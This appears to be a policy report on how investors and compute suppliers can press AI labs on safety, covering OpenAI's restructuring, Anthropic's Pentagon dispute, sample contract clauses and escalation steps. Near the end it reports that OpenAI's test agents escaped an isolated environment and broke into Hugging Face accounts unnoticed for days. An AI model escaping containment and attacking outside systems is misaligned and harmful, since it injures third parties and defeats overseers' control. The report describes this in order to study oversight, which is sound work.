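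The restructuring also needed Microsoft's approval under the 2019 agreement. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI, but its veto over structural changes gave it a strong bargaining position. Under the old terms, if OpenAI's board declared that the lab had achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), Microsoft would lose access to later models. Under the new terms an independent panel has to make that declaration, so the non-profit's directors lost a power over their largest backer. Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 whatever the panel decides. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work.

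OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new corporation. The non-profit has a minority of the shares but appoints and removes the corporation's directors.

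*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments Jennings obtained before agreeing not to object. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the corporation also needs the non-profit's approval before it issues any new shares that carry votes on directors. SoftBank's money therefore helped to make OpenAI a more ordinary company, but investors still don't choose its board.

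Critics doubt that the non-profit will use these powers. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because he had seen no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his view, since in spring 2026 every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. One rule puts the mission first on safety matters. The campaign Not For Private Gain called this rule a critical foundation, but regretted that it doesn't explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying. Still, the safety committee's right to stop a release is a stronger protection than any that Microsoft or SoftBank is known to have requested.

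The investors' deadline probably helped the attorneys general, since OpenAI had good reason to accept conditions that would let it finish restructuring in 2025. A long delay could have cost it up to $20 billion from SoftBank, and the 2024 investors could eventually have asked for their money back. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

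### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors faced a different choice, because the company was already insisting on restrictions that could cost it money. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

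In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth said the label would force every government contractor to drop Anthropic in all parts of its business, and Anthropic replied that he had no such power. Sales to businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $19 billion, so a ban on Hegseth's terms would have threatened far more revenue than a single contract.

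Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reports that in the following days the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the administration. Several complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But the investors also told Anthropic that they supported it, and their talks centred on avoiding a ban across all defence contractors. On this account, they wanted Anthropic to settle the dispute, though not necessarily by abandoning its limits.

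Smaller investors were openly divided. Mathews (2026) spoke to six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the limits, but was disappointed that the argument had become public and pointed out that America's adversaries faced fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had defended Amodei in an article. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Six of roughly 270 investors are too few to show what most investors thought, and the largest have much more influence than these six.

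Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei but declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up at a meeting with Hegseth. A trade group that included Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote a letter expressing concern about labelling a company a supply chain risk over a procurement dispute, but the letter didn't name Anthropic. A company as large as Amazon has its own business with the government to consider, which makes it a cautious ally for a lab in this position.

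Anthropic kept its limits and filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. Axios expected an appeal.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*,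 reports.

Anthropic petitioned against the September ruling on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. According to MeriTalk, contractors could still use Claude for other work after the April rulings.

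The ban that investors feared in March has therefore not taken full effect, and Anthropic's sales have not collapsed. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone nearly matched the annual revenue it was on course for when the dispute began. The investors who expected little damage have been right so far, although the California ruling helped limit it.

### Backers that wanted more caution

Some backers have wanted labs to be more careful. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. As a donor, it had no shares to protect. The board seat gave it more formal power than Microsoft had in 2023, for far less money, but it's hard to tell from outside which decisions the seat changed.

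Microsoft made a much weaker attempt in early 2018, when it supplied compute to OpenAI but hadn't yet invested. Its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suggested to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that they work together on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans". Horvitz wrote afterwards that the conversation was friendly but that he sensed little interest. He had attached no condition to the request, and Microsoft had little to offer in return because it was reluctant to pay for more compute at the time.

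The investors who defended Anthropic in 2026 wanted it to keep limits it had already chosen, which is easier to support than a new restriction. Their support still mattered, because the company might otherwise have heard only from investors who wanted a settlement.

### When profit and safety diverge

An investor can lose no more than it put in, while the damage from an AI accident could be many times larger and fall on other people. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion can add $1 billion to its value by releasing a model a month early without finishing a safety test, but the early release has a 0.5% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the lab and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss from an accident is $0.5 billion, so they profit on average from the early release, while the expected loss to other people is $5 billion.

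Suppose instead that the early release carries a 10% chance of an embarrassing failure that drives away customers and takes $20 billion off the lab's value. The shareholders' expected loss is $2 billion, so they should want the test. Investors therefore have a decent financial reason to prevent failures that customers are likely to notice and punish, but much less of one to prevent rare disasters.

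For a supplier that also invests, sales of compute can matter more than its shares. In 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that the cap on investors' returns from OpenAI was larger than 90% of public companies, and that Microsoft would make its real money from cloud revenue. Even a tight cap on profits wouldn't have removed Microsoft's reason to favour growth.

There is a reasonable case that profit and safety often coincide. One investor, recalling a 2023 dinner at which Amodei talked about the risks of AI, told Mathews that language models would never succeed commercially unless people could trust them. During the Pentagon dispute, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. Some investors also thought Amodei would alienate employees and customers who liked his stance if he was seen to give in. When staff and customers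 care about safety, investors have to care too, because losing those people is expensive. But in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted the same outcome as the investors, and the board lost its authority as a result.

A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason than a venture fund to give up some of a lab's profit for safety, because it would also lose money on its other holdings if an AI accident shut down hospitals and banks. But even a large pension fund may hold only a tiny stake in any one lab.

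### How much pressure stays private

Most of what people know about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came out through Musk's lawsuit. The texts about directors became public more than two years after Altman and Microsoft exchanged them, and most of the candidates' names came out only at the trial. Horvitz's suggestion became public after about eight years. Even Microsoft's investment of up to $2 billion in March 2021 stayed secret until January 2023. One Anthropic investor told Albergotti that the company had asked them to say nothing about the Pentagon.

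The lack of a public request is weak evidence that nobody made one privately. If one private request in 20 becomes public, ten requests would leave no public trace about 60% of the time. The true rate is unknown and may differ by type of request. Musk's lawyers chose documents that supported his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so they had good reason to publish Microsoft's commercial demands and little reason to publish a request for more testing. A lab that delays a model because an investor is worried doesn't need to disclose the investor's role, and may prefer to take the credit itself.

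## Building safety conditions into investment and compute contracts

Safety conditions in a contract are firmer than a private request because they set out what the lab must do and what the backer can do if it doesn't, and a court can enforce them. The largest backers of AI labs already negotiate detailed conditions, but those made public mostly concern revenue, computing capacity and corporate structure.

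### Why the terms have to come first

A backer can refuse a deal for any reason before it signs, but afterwards it can withhold money or machines only for reasons the contract allows. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) contains the letter in which it promised to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI's shares, on top of a first purchase of about $15 billion. Amazon can choose when to buy until OpenAI gives notice of a stock-market listing, or until another event that Amazon redacted from the published copy. It then has to buy whatever remains, and OpenAI can ask a Delaware court to order the purchase. If Amazon later decided that OpenAI was testing its models carelessly, it would still have to buy the shares unless a condition in the letter covered such testing.

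Shift suggests that companies without leverage ask how they could have created it earlier in the relationship. The OECD recommends screening suppliers and customers before doing business with them. For example, a cloud company could refuse to quote for a large order until the lab has explained which tests it runs before a release. The OECD also suggests deciding in advance how severe and how likely a risk must be to trigger a closer look. An investor that has done this knows which conditions it wants before negotiations start.

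Competition among investors weakens this early leverage. Six firms led the funding round Anthropic announced in May 2026, and the company named 18 other significant investors and three memory chip makers. A fund that insisted on a safety condition could easily have lost its place to one that didn't.

A supplier of scarce compute is harder to replace than an investor. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors were offering to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At an $800 billion valuation, the same stake would have cost about $11.4 billion. A supplier with that much bargaining power could accept a smaller discount in return for a safety condition.

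### What investors can ask for

A term sheet is a short summary of a deal that the two sides agree on before their lawyers draft the full contracts. Most of it usually isn't binding, but renegotiating it is awkward, and the other investors in a round tend to accept the lead investor's terms. A safety condition therefore has its best chance if the lead investor puts it in the term sheet. One sentence could be enough, such as a promise that the lab will follow its published safety policy and tell investors before changing it.

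The full contracts include an investors' rights agreement. The US venture capital trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), publishes a model that companies can adapt, and NVCA (2025) lists information rights among the most common subjects of these agreements. Information rights usually give investors accounts and budgets, but they could also give them a list of serious incidents and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. These rights don't let investors change anything, but investors need to know that a lab skipped a test before they can object.

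The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It found that such partnerships already give the cloud companies access to financial and model performance data. FTC staff warned that the companies could use this information to build competing products. A lab therefore has a good reason not to give detailed test results to a cloud company such as Google. It could instead show them to an independent auditor who tells the cloud company only the conclusion.

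A side letter gives one investor rights that others in the same funding round may not have. Google first signed one with Anthropic in October 2022. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) learned of the rights it gave Google only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). An investor can use a side letter to obtain a safety promise without persuading the other investors, but outsiders may never learn of the promise.

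Some investors get a director or an observer on the board. A director votes and owes legal duties to the company, while an observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. An observer who hears that management plans to skip a test can object before the release. Microsoft gained the right to an observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

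Investors often negotiate vetoes, called protective provisions, over listed decisions such as a sale of the company. They could extend the list to include weakening the safety policy or releasing a model that has failed a test.

Releasing money in stages gives an investor several chances to check on the lab. Amazon's further $15 billion for Anthropic is staged, but Amazon's quarterly report ties it to Amazon's own deliveries of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A safety condition would add a check on something Anthropic does.

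A warranty is a statement of fact that one side promises is true. OpenAI's warranties to Amazon must still be true at each later purchase, and OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer has to sign a certificate confirming it. A safety warranty could state that the lab has followed its published policy for every model released since the last payment, so a senior executive would have to check this before signing. Under a common exception, many of OpenAI's warranties can be wrong without releasing Amazon from the purchase, as long as the error wouldn't have a material adverse effect. Contracts normally define that as serious damage to the company's business, which a skipped safety test seldom causes. A safety warranty would therefore need to apply without this exception.

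Venture funds have been more willing to publish principles than contract terms. In November 2023 more than 30 firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI written by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. The commitments include testing and transparency, but a start-up that ignores them hasn't broken a contract with its investors.

### What compute suppliers can ask for

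A cloud company has more opportunities than an investor to attach safety conditions, because it provides its service to an AI lab every day for years, while an investor pays only a few times.

| Term | What it is | What it could require of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use terms | A list of things the customer may not do with the machines | No release of a model trained on them before tests for dangerous capabilities |
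| Incident reporting | A duty to tell the supplier about certain events | Notice within two days if someone steals model weights |
| Audit | A right to have an expert check the customer's records | A yearly check that the lab follows its own safety policy |
| Right to suspend | A right to stop some or all of the service without ending the contract | A pause in new capacity while a serious breach continues |
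| Renewal tied to conduct | More capacity or a better price for a customer with a good record | No extension for a lab that released a model without finishing its tests |

Labs already accept duties like these for commercial reasons. OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days after its senior managers learn of a "Specified Event". If such an event happens before OpenAI lists its shares and is still unresolved a year after the listing, Amazon no longer has to buy any remaining shares. Amazon redacted the definition of the event as confidential and not material, so it may have nothing to do with safety. But a safety clause could also require quick notice, provide a way to declare the problem resolved, and set a deadline after which the investor no longer has to provide the remaining money.

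When Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with compute in May 2026, he wrote on X that it could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release didn't mention this. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called it a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

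SpaceX hardly needs such a right, because after an initial period it can cancel on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Musk said SpaceX might want the machines back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Cancelling for that reason does little for safety, since Anthropic can't tell what it would have to do to keep the machines.

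Broadcom's agreement to finance Anthropic's chip rent has a milder remedy. Rijo found that notes Anthropic issues in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year, while notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. A supplier could attach a similar charge to a breach of safety terms, which would hurt the supplier much less than cutting off a large customer.

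A lab that gains $500 million by skipping a safety test can pay a $400 million contractual charge and still come out ahead. US and English courts may also refuse to enforce a charge that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and a supplier would struggle to estimate its own losses from an untested model because most of the danger falls on other people. Withholding future compute capacity is legally safer, provided the contract makes the tests a condition of delivery.

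### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

The best-known contract term about advanced AI limited the backer's rights. Under its original agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose access to later models once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In principle, this kept the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is fine as a mission statement but hard to apply in a contract worth billions, because someone has to decide which work counts and how much of it is "most". TechRadar called the original clause a "rather vague trigger" that OpenAI alone could pull.

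In 2023 the companies agreed on a more concrete test, which became public in December 2024. They would consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This was easier to measure but had little to do with danger, since a system that can help someone make a biological weapon may earn nothing. It also suited Microsoft, one of those investors, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI's technology could generate all the profit it was owed.

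In October 2025, an independent panel took over the decision on whether AGI had been reached, but that decision now had fewer consequences, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. According to OpenAI, those rights now included models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails. A finding of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, it had to stay under a new compute limit, well above what today's systems use in training.

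These terms lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft said the new agreement gave both companies greater predictability. OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider.

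Over seven years, the test for AGI changed from a definition in a charter to a profit figure to a panel's decision, and then disappeared. The clause put more money at risk as OpenAI's models improved, so OpenAI and Microsoft both had a growing reason to replace it. Backers can expect the same pressure on any safety clause that takes effect only when a lab reaches a very advanced stage, because by then both the lab and the backer will have a lot to lose from it.

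### The limits on Amazon's and Google's rights over Anthropic

The CMA investigated in 2024 whether Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger law. Google held non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Its agreements to supply compute and distribute Anthropic's models weren't exclusive. The CMA accepted that a right to be consulted could in principle give an investor influence, but concluded that Google didn't have material influence.

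Amazon's stake in Anthropic is also capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, as Zinner explains. The caps therefore don't protect Anthropic. Its preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), which suggests that Amazon had waived its cap or planned to.

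The cap did leave Amazon with $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic that hadn't converted into shares by the October filing. When these loans fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. This puts Amazon in a stronger position than most lenders, because it can collect part of the debt without going to court.

A backer can have more influence than its formal rights give it. Macfarlanes reports that the CMA also examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and found that Microsoft's vetoes didn't go beyond "typical financial investor protections". But the companies' internal documents showed that Microsoft regularly talked to OpenAI's senior managers and used its position as the largest investor to exert considerable influence over commercial policy.

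Merger law also discourages strong safety conditions. The CMA's examples of influence include a backer that could threaten to withdraw loans if the company doesn't follow a particular policy, and a safety condition on staged money is a threat of this kind. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) adds dependence on an investor's compute to these examples. The CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold that applied at the time. At its current revenue of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would exceed that threshold if half a percent of its sales came from the UK.

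A review wouldn't necessarily stop a backer from imposing a safety condition, but it would take time and add legal fees. A narrow condition that leaves the decision to an independent auditor should carry less risk than a general right to approve the lab's plans.

### A sample clause

Suppose a cloud company has agreed to deliver new machines to a lab every few months. Its first draft of a safety clause might look like this:

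| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The lab releases a model before finishing the tests that its safety policy required on the day both companies signed this contract. |
| Evidence | The lab tells the supplier within two business days. An auditor chosen by both companies at signing reads the test records. |
| Decision-maker | The auditor decides within 14 days whether the lab finished the tests, and the decision binds both companies. |
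| Time to correct | The lab then has 30 days to finish the tests or withdraw the model. |
| Remedy | If it does neither, the supplier may hold back machines it hasn't yet delivered until the lab finishes the tests. |

The trigger is much clearer than "harm humanity" or AGI, because an auditor can check the records to see whether the lab finished a test. Tying it to the policy on the day of signing stops the lab from avoiding it by weakening the policy later. But tests go out of date, so the lab should be able to replace one if the auditor agrees that the new test is at least as strict. The clause also doesn't cover models that the lab uses only internally, or models that pass every test but turn out to be dangerous. A broader trigger would catch more of these cases but would cause more disputes over its meaning.

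Giving the lab 30 days to correct a breach is a serious mistake. That period is reasonable for a late payment, because the customer can fix the breach by paying. Here, the lab could release the model immediately, finish a month of testing while the auditor works and the 30 days run, and face no penalty. If the lab has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model. A better clause would require the chief executive to certify before each release that the tests are complete, much as OpenAI has to certify its warranties to Amazon. A release without a certificate would trigger the remedy immediately.

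The supplier must also be willing to carry out its threat. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the lab $500 million and a complete cut-off would cost it $12 billion. A cut-off would also hurt the supplier so badly that the lab might put the chance of one at 2%. Its expected loss would then be $240 million, so it would skip the test. Now suppose the supplier threatened only to hold back new machines for three months, which would cost the lab $300 million a month. If compute is scarce, the supplier can rent the machines to someone else, so the lab might put the chance at 80%. Its expected loss would be $720 million, and it would finish the test. The smaller threat works better because the lab is more likely to believe it. The clause should set a minimum period of three months so that the lab can't end the penalty early by finishing the test.

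The biggest weakness is probably that the supplier can waive the conditions. If the contract says only that the supplier "may" hold back machines, it is free to do nothing, and a company that earns money from every machine it delivers will often prefer that. Amazon, for example, can waive the conditions on its purchase of OpenAI's shares. If a supplier overlooks several breaches, a court may decide that the lab was entitled to expect the same treatment next time, unless the contract rules this out. Holding back the machines should therefore be automatic after a breach, and the supplier should need the auditor's written consent to deliver them anyway.

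The two companies could still renegotiate the whole clause, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Amazon and OpenAI can change any term of their letter by written agreement, and nobody else has a right to enforce it. That is normal in a commercial contract, but a safety clause mainly protects outsiders, who would have no say if both companies dropped it. The contract could give an independent body, such as OpenAI's safety committee, the right to enforce the clause and require its consent to changes. That committee would fit because it can already stop a release. Publishing the clause would also help, because journalists and regulators would notice if it were removed. The companies would probably resist both ideas, since they would lose the freedom to settle problems privately.

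### Whether investor vetoes could make labs less safe

An investor with a veto can use it to make a lab go faster. If Microsoft had been able to veto OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, it probably would have done so. The objections that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised to possible OpenAI directors were about competitors rather than safety. The conditions SoftBank and others attached to their investments in 2024 and 2025 concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Stronger rights for these investors would mostly have increased commercial pressure.

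Anthropic has long said that its safety mission requires keeping control away from its biggest and newest shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes how the founders' votes and the trust keep control from them. The arrangement prevents an impatient fund from voting out a cautious chief executive.

But founders can be impatient too. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, though it will accept outside evaluators inside the company. If he's right, keeping investors out removes one source of pressure for speed, but competition remains, and a careful investor loses the chance to object.

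The risks of giving an investor a veto depend on what it covers. A right to approve the annual budget or the choice of chief executive gives the investor influence over nearly everything, including how much the lab spends on safety. A right to approve any change to the safety policy is also risky, because the investor could block a stricter policy that would delay a product. A right to block only changes that weaken the policy avoids this problem, if an independent expert decides which changes weaken it.

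A competitor could misuse even a veto over releases. Google could use one to delay an Anthropic model while it finished its own, or offer to drop its objection in return for a better commercial deal. The veto is safer with a body that owns no shares and sells no models, such as Anthropic's trust. An investor could make its funding conditional on the lab giving the trust that power, instead of holding a veto itself.

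## Escalation from private talks to the threat of leaving

Backers can press a lab to change even if their contracts contain no safety condition, and those whose contracts do contain one usually try to settle a problem before invoking it. Investors call this stewardship, which means using votes, dialogue and other rights to influence the companies they own. Escalation means applying stronger pressure when weaker pressure has failed.

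### The steps in stewardship guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a UK regulator, publishes one of the best-known stewardship codes, the *UK Stewardship Code 2026*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Signing is voluntary for pension funds and fund managers, but signatories must report every year on how they applied the code's principles. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international network of investors, and the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), a membership body for investors, publish similar advice for use in any country.

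All three leave the investor to choose the measures and their order, but the usual sequence from mild to severe is roughly this:

| Step | What the investor does | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private dialogue | Asks managers for a specific change by a specific date | Access to managers |
| Letter to the board | Writes to the chair or the responsible committee | Directors who can overrule the managers |
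| Joint engagement | Makes the same request together with other investors | Willing partners, and care with the law on acting together |
| Public statement | Tells the press or the market what it asked for | No confidentiality terms that forbid it |
| Vote against directors | Opposes the directors it holds responsible | Shares with a vote on directors |
| Shareholder resolution | Puts its request to a vote of all shareholders | Voting shares and, in practice, a listed company |
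| Reduced holding | Sells some of its shares and explains why | A liquid market, meaning one with ready buyers |
| Exit | Sells everything | A liquid market |

The lists differ in places. The 2020 edition of ICGN's principles also includes nominating directors, taking legal action and threatening to exit. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Guidance* (2025) adds talks with regulators and policymakers. The FRC also points out that a measure counts as escalation only if the investor intends a meaningful increase in pressure. For example, a fund that writes to every company it owns each spring is not escalating when it sends that letter to an AI lab.

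The company also has to notice the pressure. A 2024 draft of ICGN's revised principles suggested that investors could escalate by changing the model they use to value the company. In *Revision of the ICGN Global Stewardship Principles*, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's government pension fund, doubted that this would work, partly because investors don't usually tell the company about such changes. NBIM preferred another addition, which was for investors to announce to the market how they intend to vote.

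Most of these lists understate the importance of dates. A lab can agree every year to take safety more seriously without changing anything, but if an investor asks it to let an outside team test its next model before 1 March, both sides will know by then whether it has. PRI advises investors to set objectives and milestones for their engagement and to track the results. The UK charity ShareAction goes further in *Introducing a standardised framework for escalating engagement with companies*, which combines a structured timeline with five levels of pressure, from private persuasion through public challenge and votes to reducing holdings and full divestment.

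### The OECD's list for AI investors

The OECD's ten suggestions for investors in AI cover more of the work that comes before a dispute. The OECD advises investors to include harm to people in their risk assessments and consult those who might be affected. It suggests that they raise concerns with each company and ask it to explain why it is adopting AI systems. They can also coordinate with other investors, support better industry standards and sign public pledges. When necessary, they can file shareholder resolutions. If other methods fail, they can vote against directors or sell, as long as their clients' mandate allows it. The tenth suggestion is that investors announce publicly when they sell or exclude a company because it failed to carry out due diligence.

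The question about adopting AI systems suits an investor in a bank buying a chatbot better than an investor in the lab that built it. The list also includes no dates or letter to the board, and it combines voting against directors and selling shares in one item, although an investor gives up almost nothing by voting and loses its influence as a shareholder by selling.

The OECD's advice for all companies in the AI industry fills some of these gaps by recommending corrective action plans with clear deadlines and ways to measure improvement. It also allows a company to warn, in private or in public, that it may end the relationship. The OECD's separate advice for institutional investors includes a useful intermediate step, which FCLTGlobal's *interactive portal to global stewardship codes* summarises as reducing the holding, explaining why, and engaging more intensively.

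### Steps for holders of private shares

Most stewardship advice is written for investors in listed companies whose shareholders elect the board. PRI (2024) asked ICGN to make its principles more useful to investors in privately held companies, which included OpenAI and, until November 2026, Anthropic.

OpenAI's investors can't vote its directors out, because the non-profit appoints them. They also can't sell a little each month on a stock exchange to show their displeasure. However, some of them have information rights or a seat on the board. A sequence for them could look like this:

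1. Ask managers for a specific change by a specific date.
2. Use information rights or a board observer to check whether the change has happened, and write to the board if it hasn't.
3. Ask the lead investor and other large holders to make the same request.
4. Refuse any consent that the lab needs under the investors' contracts, if the contracts allow a refusal on these grounds.
5. Decline to buy new shares in the next funding round, and tell the lab why.
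6. Sell.

Refusing to buy new shares largely takes the place of voting. It works best on a lab that needs money and has few other willing investors, which hasn't been true of OpenAI or Anthropic recently.

A pension fund that owns part of a lab through a venture fund usually can't talk to the lab as a shareholder, but it can press the venture fund's managers. The FRC mentions advisory committees, where some of a fund's investors sit. A pension fund with a seat on one could ask the managers which safety questions they put to the lab before the last funding round. The pension fund can also decline to invest in the managers' next fund, and they have good reason to worry about that.

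Anthropic's shares now trade on a stock exchange, but its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. A resolution they oppose can't pass, but the vote could still show how many other shareholders want a change. If a resolution won 30% of all votes with the founders' special share cast against it, about 60% of the Class A votes would have supported it. Anthropic would find that harder to dismiss than a letter from one fund. ICGN advises investors in companies like this to meet the controlling shareholders as well as the managers and directors, and to challenge unequal voting structures. At Anthropic, that would mean talking to the founders, who also run the company, and to the trustees who choose most of the board.

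### Steps for compute suppliers

Stewardship codes were written for investors, so a cloud or chip company has to build its own sequence, mostly from the OECD's general advice:

1. Ask the lab for a corrective plan with dates, through the staff who manage the account.
2. Have senior executives raise the matter with the lab's chief executive and board.
3. Withhold extras such as discounts, early access to new chips or help from the supplier's engineers.
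4. Warn the lab that it won't get more capacity after a certain date unless it carries out the plan.
5. Suspend part of the service while the lab fixes the problem.
6. End the contract or let it expire.

Every step from the third onwards depends on the contract. Suppliers' main advantage over investors is that they can suspend service temporarily. A cloud company can stop renting out some machines for a month and then start again, while an investor that sells its shares may have to pay much more to buy them back. A supplier can also limit the suspension to the dangerous activity, for example by disconnecting the machines that run one risky experiment without affecting the lab's ordinary customers. This would cost the supplier much less than a full suspension.

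### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be offline. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff hadn't told them to do this and didn't notice for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

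The agents reached four accounts. Perrigo describes the security flaw they used as never seen before, but *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Both can be true, since a crude attack can exploit a previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI's agents caused this harm, so OpenAI had to stop it and provide a remedy. Its backers were probably only directly linked to it, unless one of them had encouraged OpenAI to run the test without proper isolation. They were still expected to use their leverage. If they had started on Monday 27 July, a reasonable timetable might have been:

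| By | An investor | A compute supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Asks managers for a full account, and for confirmation that no similar test is running | Finds out whether its machines ran the agents, and asks OpenAI to isolate any that did |
| 14 August | Writes to the non-profit's safety committee to ask for outside investigators with complete records | Asks for a dated plan to contain agents on its machines |
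| 15 September | Asks, with other backers, for whatever the investigation still lacks | Has its senior executives repeat the request, and offers security engineers |
| 1 October | States publicly what OpenAI hasn't provided | Stops offering extra capacity until OpenAI completes the plan |
| Before any paused training restarts | Tells OpenAI that it won't join the next funding round | Holds back machines it hasn't delivered, if the contract allows |
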